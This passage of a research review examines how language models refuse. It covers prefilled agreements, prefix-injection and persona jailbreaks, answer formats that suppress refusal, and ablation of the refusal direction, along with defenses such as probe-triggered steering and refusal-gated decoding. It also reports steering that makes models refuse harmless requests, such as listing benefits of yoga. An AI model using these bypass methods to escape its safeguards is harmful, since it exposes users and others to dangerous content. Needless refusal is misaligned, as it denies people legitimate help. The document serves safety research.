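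Ministral shows most clearly that a model can have information about harm in its internal state and still not refuse. The probe could almost always detect a harmful reply from that state, but Ministral often failed to refuse when given a new turn.

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, found an even sharper separation between detecting harm and refusing. In Codestral-Mamba, a code model that rarely refuses, a probe distinguished harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, yet strengthening the model's refusal direction never produced a coherent refusal. They also detected harm in the internal states of five base models. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence that any safety training has survived a forced opening. A refusal after the reinserted header is stronger evidence, because the model produces it without an outside classifier.

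The probe also kept working after fine-tuning weakened the models' own refusals. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, the probe still stopped more than 99% of harmful replies with 100-token openings. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, it stopped about 90% in Gemma 2 and nearly all in Llama 2. Fine-tuning can evidently change how a model responds to a harmful request while leaving most of the information about harm in place.

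### Turning on the refusal direction

Bosco and Srinivasan also built a defense that forces refusal through the model's activations instead of its text. A probe reads the user's prompt once. If it estimates a probability of harm above 50%, the software changes the output of eight layers at every token:

new output = output + α × refusal direction

The refusal direction is the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, and the constant α sets how strongly it is applied. If the probe does not fire, the model runs unchanged.

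The main test used Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model, which carries information forward in a running memory instead of using attention, as most language models do. The attack was prefix injection, a prompt that tells the model to begin its reply by agreeing. Over 600 attempts, the attack success rate fell from 98.2% to 3.3%. The model still wrote its own opening, so this did not test forced agreement.

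The defense also reduced the success rate of prefix injection from 98% to 14% in Mistral 7B and from 25% to 0% in Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 47.5% to 27.5% in RWKV-6, another model without attention.

The probe's false alarm rate depended heavily on the test set. The probe did not fire on safe requests similar to its training data, and Falcon-Mamba refused 12.0% of them with or without the defense. Steering every reply, without the probe, raised this to 86.0%. On OR-Bench-hard, a more difficult set of harmless requests, the probe wrongly fired on 21%, and the defense raised the refusal rate from 32.5% to 46.3%.

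The model refused 94% of the OR-Bench requests that the probe had wrongly flagged. It would have refused some of them anyway, but the high rate suggests that a model rarely escapes a refusal forced through its activations, even when the request is harmless. Returning a stock refusal whenever the probe fired gave the same protection against attacks and refused about the same share of harmless requests (47.5%), so the steering is more useful as an experiment than as a defense.

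Probes can also respond to the format of a jailbreak even when the request inside it is harmless. An early version fired on 78% of harmless requests placed inside a jailbreak template. Adding such requests to the training data reduced this to 0%. The same fix failed at one of the two places Bosco and Srinivasan tested in Zamba2, a hybrid model, where the probe still fired on every such request.

### Steered refusals can turn into answers

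The defense was weaker against prompts that gave Falcon-Mamba a persona, reducing their success rate only from 81.5% to 30.0%. With the defense, 169 of 200 replies opened with a refusal disclaimer, compared with 13 without it. But at least 28 of the steered replies then helped with the harmful request, so steering, like fine-tuning, can produce refuse-then-comply replies. In Mistral, the same kind of steering raised the success rate of persona attacks from 63.5% to 78.0%.

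Steering has a more serious weakness on longer replies. The main results come from replies of at most 64 tokens. At 256 tokens, prefix injection succeeded 17.5% of the time and persona attacks 55.0%, and most of the steered text was no longer coherent. Weaker steering kept the text coherent but gave no protection, and none of the strengths that Bosco and Srinivasan tried achieved both at this length.

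The 3.3% is therefore good evidence that steering can start a refusal, but not that the refusal lasts. Any-Depth Alignment does not depend on the first refusal lasting, because it rechecks the reply as the model writes it.

### A short trial before the reply

Howard and colleagues addressed a different problem, refusals that disappear when the software chooses tokens more randomly. Their method, refusal-gated decoding, first runs a short trial in which the software always picks the most probable token. After each token, the method compares the text with a list of the model's usual refusal openings.

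As soon as the trial stops matching the list, the software discards it and samples a reply from the original prompt at the chosen temperature. For example, a trial that begins with "I" could still become a refusal, but one that continues "I think" might match nothing on the list. If the trial keeps matching, the model finishes the refusal and the user receives it.

At a temperature of 2.0, ordinary sampling preserved 91.9% of the refusals the models gave when they always chose the most probable token. The trial raised this to 98.3%, averaged over seven models and three sets of requests. For requests the models did not refuse, the trial increased the typical response time by 2.2% to 4.3%.

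The improvement is larger when someone can ask repeatedly. In the trial, when each refused request was tried ten times, the share that received at least one coherent non-refusal fell from the 14.5–38.2% given earlier to 1.5–11.9%, depending on the model.

However, the method preserves unnecessary refusals along with useful ones, and it doesn't prevent the model from answering harmful requests that it would normally answer. It also tests the model's own opening, so its success provides little evidence about recovery after a forced one.

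### How well a natural opening predicts refusal

An opening on the list reliably indicated refusal, but an opening missing from it was less informative. The table shows, in percentages, how often the trial missed a refusal and what happened when the software then sampled a new reply at a temperature of 2.0.

| Model | Refusals missed by the trial | Missed cases where the new reply did not refuse | All refusals lost |
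|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.3 | 20.6 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 7.4 | 28.3 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 9.8 | 28.5 | 3.1 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 7.6 | 22.7 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8.2 | 36.8 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 2.7 | 29.3 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5 | 40.4 | 1.1 |

Only 4.3% of the missed refusals began by complying and declined later. Most opened with a deflection, an objection or a refusal in words the list did not include. Replies that change direction are therefore much rarer than the miss rates suggest, and a better list could catch many of the other missed refusals.

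The wording of a refusal also depends on the request. In one set of clearly harmful requests, 87 of Qwen2.5's 91 refusals began "I'm sorry, but I", but the trial missed a fifth of the model's refusals overall. The missed refusals probably came mostly from milder requests, where explaining or redirecting makes more sense.

Howard and colleagues could also predict refusal from the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt. In all seven models, a randomly chosen refusal scored higher than a randomly chosen answer more than 99% of the time. An unforced opening therefore mostly reflects an outcome that the model's state already makes likely. Forcing the opening breaks the link between the two, which is why it can have such a strong effect even though the prompt has not changed.

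High-temperature sampling can also break the connection. At a temperature of 2.0, 43% of Qwen2.5's samples for requests it would normally refuse diverged from the usual opening within four tokens. About half of these no longer matched a known refusal. The rest still refused with different wording, but an internal feature linked to refusal was active only about half as often.

### What replaces the first few tokens in diffusion models?

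Diffusion language models start with a row of blank positions and fill them in over a series of denoising steps, rather than writing from left to right. At each step, the model predicts a token for every position, and the software makes some of those predictions permanent, so the last word of a reply can be in place before the first.

Diffusion models make it possible to separate when a word appears from where it appears. In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) inserted a refusal or an agreement at different positions in a 128-token reply before the first denoising step. They tested the aligned and base versions of two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers.

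| Forced text and position | LLaDA, aligned | LLaDA, base | Dream, aligned | Dream, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 86.3 | 1.9 | 66.5 |
| Refusal, at the start | 0.3 | 7.7 | 0.0 | 10.9 |
| Refusal, halfway | 0.6 | 35.5 | 1.9 | 48.6 |
| Refusal, three quarters through | 1.9 | 41.9 | 1.9 | 60.4 |
| Agreement, at the start | 93.9 | 94.6 | 74.1 | 93.3 |
| Agreement, halfway | 38.3 | 85.9 | 5.1 | 73.8 |
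| Agreement, three quarters through | 29.7 | 88.8 | 5.1 | 70.3 |

Forced text had the strongest effect at the start, but in LLaDA it still mattered three quarters of the way through. Aligned Dream was much less sensitive to agreements placed late. One LLaDA reply began with a refusal but gave harmful instructions after an agreement placed further on.

Like left-to-right base models, these base models honored forced refusals at the start fairly well despite having no safety training. The tendency to match a refusal already in the response therefore does not require generating text in order. The harm rates after forced refusals may be somewhat too low, because Llama Guard 3 judged the responses and refusal sentences can mislead classifiers in its family.

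A second experiment varied when the software intervened. At a chosen step, if the model's top prediction at any position was "sorry" or "can't", the software made that word permanent. This reduced harmful answers most when done in the earliest steps, and the benefit faded after about step 8 in the base models and by steps 16 to 32 in the aligned ones. Part of this decline could be because the software changed nothing when neither word was the top prediction, which may have been more common at later steps.

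Wang, Shi and colleagues conclude that the earliest denoising steps play part of the role that the first few tokens play in other models, though the start of the reply still matters. They call this "shallow-step alignment".

In LLaDA, refusal words also appeared among the predictions during 98% of unsafe replies but became permanent in only 4.1%. In safe replies, the figures were 100% and 98%, and refusal words stayed among the predictions almost three times as long. Dream showed the same pattern. A decoding method reduced harmful answers in both models by making persistent refusal words permanent early, and it largely preserved the models' usefulness.

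## What do forced openings show about how refusal is represented?

The results best fit a model that judges a request while reading it and turns that judgment into a refusal or an answer early in the reply. When someone else writes the opening, the judgment can remain in the model's internal state but lose most of its influence on the text. Much less is known about what happens inside a model during a forced refusal, because almost all the internal measurements come from forced agreement.

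### Three accounts and their predictions

On the phrase account, refusal is a memorized sequence of words. "I'm sorry" leads to "but I cannot", which leads to the end of the reply, whatever the user asked. On the state account, reading the request puts the model into a refusing or complying state that lasts throughout the reply. On the judgment account, the model forms a judgment of the request but must act on it at the start of the reply, and the opening text then largely determines the rest.

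The table shows what each account predicts in its pure form.

| Request and opening | Phrase account | State account | Judgment account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, forced refusal | Honor | Honor | Honor |
| Harmful, forced agreement | Honor | Escape | Honor |
| Harmless, forced refusal | Honor | Escape | Honor |
| Harmless, forced agreement | Honor | Honor | Honor |

Only the state account predicts any escapes, but it fits the evidence poorly. Llama 3 usually went on to give the harmful answer after it was forced to begin by agreeing, and base Olmo completed most of the apologies it was forced to begin in response to safe requests.

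The phrase account fits the results better but can't explain why the request still affects the response. Olmo escaped more refusals of safe requests than of unsafe ones, and the reasons Vicuna invented depended on whether the request was harmful.

The phrase and judgment accounts make the same predictions in all four cells, so behavior alone can't easily separate them. Unlike the phrase account, the judgment account requires an internal representation of harm separate from the words of a refusal and implies that strengthening this representation early enough should bring refusal back.

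### How researchers compute the refusal direction

A language model keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at each token position, and every layer reads it and adds to it. Arditi and colleagues ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and subtracted one average from the other:

r = mean of x over harmful requests − mean of x over harmless requests

Here x is the residual stream at one layer and one token position. The researchers computed a candidate r at every layer for each control token between the request and the reply. They tested the candidates on separate requests and kept the one that best suppressed refusal when removed and induced it when added, with little effect on other behavior.

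The two interventions are:

adding: x′ = x + r

removing: x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

The vector r̂ is r scaled to a length of 1, and x · r̂ measures how far x extends along r̂. If x were (3, 4) and r̂ were (1, 0), removing the part of x along r̂ would leave (0, 4).

Both interventions worked in 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Adding the direction at a single layer, at every token position, made Gemma 7B refuse to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

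Adding the direction resembles forcing a refusal, but it acts on every token, while a prefill fixes only the first few words. The stated reason also differs from Vicuna's usual excuses after a forced apology, which were about missing abilities or information. One example proves little, but we would expect a claim of danger if r carried some information about harm as well as refusal. The subtraction can't separate the two because the harmful requests were also the ones the models refused.

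### Separating harm from refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared two token positions, the last token of the user's request and the last control token before the reply. They had noticed that models refused harmful requests much less often when the prompt lacked the control tokens after the request, which suggested that refusal forms at those tokens.

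The informative cases were the models' mistakes, where they answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the end of the request, the activations in these cases still grouped by whether the request was harmful. Just before the reply, they grouped by whether the model refused, so the harmful requests it answered now resembled harmless ones.

This pattern could also arise if the model's assessment of harm changed between the two positions. Zhao and colleagues therefore computed a separate direction at each position and tested the effect of each. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not, so it had to use an agreeable word to acknowledge harm.

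| Request | Change to the activations | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | None | No |
| Make a cake | Add harmfulness direction | Certainly |
| Make a cake | Add refusal direction | No |
| A harmful request | None | Certainly |
| A harmful request | Subtract harmfulness direction | No |
| A harmful request | Add refusal direction | No |

The harmfulness direction changed the answer as a change in the model's judgment would. The refusal direction led to "No" for both requests, even though "No" was wrong for the harmful one, so it seems to promote negative words more than a belief that the request is dangerous. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

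A reader of the forum post on this work objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. One of the researchers agreed that the refusal direction may work more shallowly, by directly eliciting the tokens models use to refuse. If so, the refusal direction fits the phrase account better than its name suggests, and the harmfulness direction is better evidence for the judgment account.

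The harm representation is also more durable than refusal. Zhao and colleagues report that fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests barely changed it. According to their summary, a detector based on this representation in Qwen2 caught 75% of harmful requests disguised with persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier.

Some of a model's representation of refusal may come from ordinary text. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, an exploratory forum post, reports that directions taken from late in a model's pretraining already had a modest effect on the finished assistant, though directions taken after the later training stages worked much better. So a model could learn what is harmful before it learns to refuse.

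### Does the separation continue inside the reply?

Zhao and colleagues looked only at the prompt. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed harmfulness and refusal directions from the first 32 tokens of replies as well as from the prompt. They compared harmful replies with harmless ones to find the harmfulness direction, and refusals with harmful answers to the same requests to find the refusal direction. They obtained those harmful answers by removing the refusal direction.

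In Llama 3.1 8B, the harm and refusal directions from the prompt and those from the reply all lay close to a single line at layer 12. At layer 27, the harm and refusal directions were nearly unrelated, but each direction from the prompt was still similar to its counterpart from the reply. Whether harm and refusal look like one thing or two therefore depends on the layer at which they are measured.

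Three kinds of successful jailbreak had different effects. A persona prompt left the harm signal in the prompt intact but suppressed refusal. A reworded request did the reverse, and a request disguised as code suppressed both. Once the model was writing the harmful answer, the harm signal was present in all three cases, though weaker for the code attack. So a model can fail to register harm in a request and still register it in its own reply.

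The refusal signal also returned under the persona and rewording attacks, but the model kept answering. Chua and colleagues conclude that the signal came too late to change the reply. They measured it for each kind of attack at the token where it peaked, which makes it look stronger than it is on average. The models also wrote their own openings, so these results don't show what a forced opening does.

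### Is one refusal direction enough?

Later work has found several refusal directions. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed one for each of 11 groups of requests. Some groups contained harmful requests, while others contained requests that were incomplete, beyond the model's abilities or based on the idea that the model was human. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few had similarities close to 0.

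Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect. The model refused more requests, both those it should refuse and harmless ones. The difference was in how it refused, such as by citing a policy, asking for missing details or deflecting the question. Joad and colleagues explain this with a set of internal features shared by all kinds of refusal and a larger number of features specific to certain topics or styles.

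Removing the direction for safety refusals largely eliminated those refusals, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the time in the groups unrelated to safety. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 groups suppressed refusal more broadly.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) used optimization to search for directions that barely affect one another. It found several that each influenced refusal more than random directions did, though the effect weakened as the search went on. Experiments by Yang, Meier and colleagues showed that in reasoning models, part of the refusal also lies in the written chain of thought.

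A single direction is enough to push a model toward refusing, but it doesn't contain everything refusal depends on. This matters for forced refusals because a stock apology may activate only one style of refusal. If a model would decline a vague request by asking for details, forcing it to begin with "I'm sorry, but I cannot" could put it in a different internal state than its own refusal would. No one appears to have compared the two states.

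### Harm that the model registers but does not act on

Kwon's study of forced agreement in four small chat models is the most detailed work on how a forced opening affects a model internally. Kwon counted refusals and also used a probe at the last token of the prompt to score each request's harmfulness from 0 to 1.

| Model | Harmful requests refused, no opening | Refused, forced agreement | Harm score, harmful requests answered | Harm score, harmless requests |
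|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100% | 3% | 0.975 | 0.055 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 98% | 5% | 0.981 | 0.048 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 63% | 0% | 0.958 | 0.044 |
| Phi-3-mini 3.8B | 100% | 0% | 0.907 | 0.122 |

The models answered requests that their activations clearly marked as harmful. Kwon counted refusals by phrase matching, but also checked a sample of Qwen2.5 1.5B's replies and found that 45 of the 48 non-refusals contained coherent harmful material.

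The experiment shows that the harm reading at the end of the prompt was strong, and that a strong reading was not enough to produce a refusal. It does not show that the reading resisted being changed by the forced opening. In these models, each token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones, so text added to the reply cannot change anything at the end of the prompt, and the reading is identical with and without the prefill.

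The judgment of harm still had a moderate influence when the opening didn't determine whether the model refused. When Kwon used a weaker opening, Qwen2.5 1.5B refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered 29. A randomly chosen refused request had a higher harm score than a randomly chosen answered one 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with 50% by chance.

A probe might also react to alarming words instead of harm. Kwon compared harmful requests with and without such words. Qwen2.5 1.5B refused all of them, and the harm scores were almost identical with and without the words. For SmolLM2, which refuses less reliably, leaving out the alarming words lowered refusals only from 66% to 59%. The probe was less dependable on unfamiliar phrasing, with an average score of 0.49 for unsafe XSTest requests, compared with 0.97 for requests like those in its training data.

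### Restoring the harm signal early in the reply

If refusal depends on converting a judgment into action, adding the harm signal to the reply itself might restore refusal. Kwon tested this in Qwen2.5 1.5B by adding the probe's harm direction at different positions. The reply consisted of the forced words and the next 18 tokens.

| Where the harm direction was added | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
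| Nowhere | 3% |
| Onset of the reply only | 9% |
| First half | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| Whole reply | 41% |

The first half accounted for the entire effect. A single position was not enough, which is consistent with shallow alignment extending over several tokens. Refusal also depended on how the forced agreement was worded, returning in 86% of cases after a very short agreement but in at most 12% after one that promised a detailed answer.

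Part of the harm direction's effect came simply from disturbing the model. In the main test, the harm direction restored refusal in 48% of cases, while random directions of the same size, applied at the same layer and strength, did so in 14% on average. A stronger intervention, replacing the whole internal state at the start of the reply with one from a harmful request, restored refusal in nearly every case. But a state from a harmless request did the same, so this result can't be attributed to harm.

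Kwon then added a different signal, the average difference between the model's state while writing its own refusal and its state after the forced agreement. This restored refusal for 74% of requests not used to compute the signal, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 12% to 18%. A random vector of the same size restored no refusals. In Phi-3-mini, the same method restored refusal in 69% of cases.

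The harm direction had almost no effect unless Kwon added it to the forced words, while the refusal state worked even when added only to the tokens the model wrote after them. This fits the judgment account well. Harm information seems to help produce a refusal only while the model is still determining how to respond, but a refusal can start later if something supplies the state that normally accompanies one.

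The phrase account can also explain part of this result. The model's state while it writes a refusal includes information about the refusal's words, so adding that state may simply make those words more likely.

### The base-model control

A forced agreement might work because it switches off a safety mechanism, or only because models tend to continue the text they are given. To find out which, Kwon blocked the model's attention to the forced words for roughly the first nine tokens after them, so the model could not use those words directly.

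Blocking attention to the forced words early in the reply raised refusals from 3% to 24% and reduced the share of replies with harmful instructions from 51% to 18%. When the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt was blocked instead, about 1% of replies were refusals and 50% had harmful instructions. Blocking attention to the forced words later in the reply had almost no effect. Most replies still did not refuse under the early block, perhaps partly because it cannot change the first new token, which the model predicts from the last forced word.

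The critical comparison used base models, which have no safety training to switch off. The table shows the percentage of replies with harmful content.

| Base model | Forced agreement | Attention to forced words blocked | Equal attention blocked elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 64 | 25 | 64 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68 | 30 | 66 |

Blocking attention made the harmful continuation much less likely in the base models too, so the forced words keep a reply going mainly through ordinary continuation, which doesn't require a special safety mechanism. Safety training affects what replaces the harmful text. The chat model shifted about eight times as much of the freed probability to refusal words as the base model did.

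This is stronger evidence about continuation than the behavioral comparisons between base and chat models, because it shows the same internal pathway operating in both. Its main weakness is scale, since Kwon ran the full set of interventions only on Qwen2.5 1.5B and Phi-3-mini. In the 7-billion-parameter chat model, blocking attention again reduced harmful content but did not clearly restore refusals.

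The content of the opening also matters. When Kwon forced Qwen2.5 1.5B to begin by agreeing to write a poem, it almost never refused the harmful request, but it gave no harmful instructions either. After the usual agreement, it gave them 47% of the time. The model continued with whatever it had been made to agree to, even if the user had asked for something else.

### Following both signals through a forced agreement

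Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, measured harm and refusal at every token of a forced agreement and the text that followed. They used a method that translates a model's intermediate activations into words from its vocabulary. One signal came from words such as "sorry" and "cannot", and the other from words such as "illegal" and "dangerous". They expressed both relative to ordinary text:

z = (c − μ) / σ

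Here c is the strength of the signal, and μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation on 500 harmless conversations. A z of 0 is average for a harmless conversation.

The refusal and harm signals both weakened as the forced text went on. By the end, the refusal signal had fallen to about the harmless level, while the harm signal remained above that level and was still detectable as the model continued. The refusal signal was stronger when a forced agreement failed to produce a harmful answer. These results are close to what the judgment account predicts and agree with Zhang and colleagues' observation that features linked to refusal were almost inactive during a harmful answer.

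It fits less well with the strong refusal signal that Chua and colleagues found during successful jailbreaks. The two studies used different attacks and defined the signals differently, and Chua and colleagues measured at the peak. The refusal signal may disappear in some harmful replies and arrive too late in others.

Yang, Zhao and Li also tested whether the lost signal matters. Their software records both signals just before the reply, uses them to set a target, and raises the refusal signal whenever it falls below that target. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers after 500 forced tokens.

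| Intervention | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen3.5 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4 | 92.3 | 91.7 | 90.7 |
| Same method, random directions | 80.5 | 0.3 | 59.1 | 53.0 |
| Same method, refusal directions | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.5 |

In three of the models, restoring the refusal signal worked far better than a random push. In Gemma 4, a random push worked just as well, so the result there is not evidence that the refusal signal itself caused the effect. Without a prefill, refusals of safe XSTest requests stayed the same in Llama and rose from 6.0% to 6.4% in Qwen3.5 and from 12.0% to 16.0% in Gemma.

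In Qwen3.5, correcting the signal only after the forced text reduced harmful answers to 4.8%, compared with 18.2% for correcting it only during that text. Refusal therefore remains possible even after a long forced opening. A model's judgment normally takes effect early in the reply, but an outside intervention can make it take effect later.

The target also depended on the harm signal, and removing that signal from the calculation raised the rate of harmful answers in Qwen3.5 from 0% to 20.8%. The model's refusal signal before the reply was evidently too weak for some requests that its harm signal correctly identified as harmful.

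### When the answer format leaves no room for a refusal

Telling a model to answer with only a letter can also keep a refusal from starting. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) studied multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B refused some of these when they were asked as open questions, but almost none when the models were told to give only a letter.

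The researchers used each layer's activations to estimate which token the model was on course to produce. On open questions, the probability of the word that usually starts Llama's refusals rose gradually from around layer 11 to layer 25. On multiple-choice questions, the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18, while that of the refusal word stayed near zero. Qwen3 showed the same pattern in later layers.

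The multiple-choice prompts also moved Llama's activations away from the refusal direction. At layer 11, the cosine similarity with that direction was 0.11 to 0.12 for questions that Llama usually refused in open form, but about 0.04 for the same questions with answer options. Ordinary harmless prompts scored about 0.03. The difference between the open and multiple-choice forms was much smaller in Qwen3.

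The instruction to reply with a letter, rather than the options themselves, was the main cause of the drop in refusal. On questions that Llama usually refused, the refusal word had a probability of about 0.5 when the prompt included the options but no format rule. Adding the instruction anywhere in the prompt cut this to about 0.05.

Epifantsev and colleagues suggest that choosing a letter competes with refusing. When they disabled the ten attention heads in Llama that contributed most to the letter, the letter's probability fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the refusal word's rose from under 0.01 to 0.05. This supports some competition in Llama, but the refusal word was still only a tenth as likely as it was without the format instruction. In Qwen3, disabling the equivalent heads did not restore refusal.

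The instruction is part of the prompt, so it can change the model's state before the reply begins, whereas a prefilled agreement cannot. But both results show that information about harm leads to refusal only if the model is also in a position where a refusal can start.

### Which account fits best?

The judgment account explains the most. Zhao and colleagues changed a model's assessment of harm without using the refusal direction, and Kwon partly restored refusal by adding harm information early in the reply. If refusal were a memorized sequence of phrases, we would have no reason to expect either result.

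The phrase account is still needed to explain what happens after the opening. Base models complete explicit refusals without any safety training, and the attention experiment shows that they also follow a forced agreement much as chat models do. Ordinary continuation probably explains most of a forced opening's effect, while the model's judgment of the request makes some continuations a little more likely.

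The state account is wrong if it means that refusal, once active, lasts by itself. The refusal signal fades within the forced text when a model is made to begin by agreeing. Fine-tuning can also weaken the link between starting a refusal and completing it. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned code model often went on to give harmful answers even when its initial probability of refusing was high. A weaker version of the account remains possible, in which the model keeps rebuilding a refusing state from the refusal it has already written.

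Deciding between that version and plain phrase continuation would require measurements under forced refusal, and these are largely missing.

| Internal test | Forced refusal | Forced agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Harm and refusal signals at each token | None found | *J-Anchor* |
| Adding harm or refusal signals to the reply | None found | Kwon, *J-Anchor* |
| Blocking attention to the forced words | None found | Kwon |
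| The same attention test in a base model | None found | Kwon |

In the nearest exception, Wang, Dravid and colleagues found that a forced apology moved base Olmo's internal state closer to its state when reading refusals in its training data. This shows that the forced words affect more than the next token. The result comes from a base model, and it doesn't show whether the change causes the rest of the refusal.

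One useful experiment would be to force a model to begin its replies to harmless requests with an apology, then remove the refusal direction while it continues. If the model still completed the refusal, the words alone would be enough to sustain it. If it answered instead, the forced words would be acting through the same internal signal as an ordinary refusal. Researchers would also need to remove a random direction for comparison, since disturbing a model can by itself make it abandon an opening.

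A second experiment would check whether a forced refusal changes the model's assessment of the request. The harm signal at the end of the prompt cannot change, because the forced opening comes after it. But the model might start to represent harm during the reply, especially if it invents a danger to justify the apology. Kwon's probe or the signals used in *J-Anchor* could measure the harm signal at each token of the reply. If it stayed low while the model explained why a recipe was dangerous, the explanation would come from the opening rather than from any judgment about the recipe.
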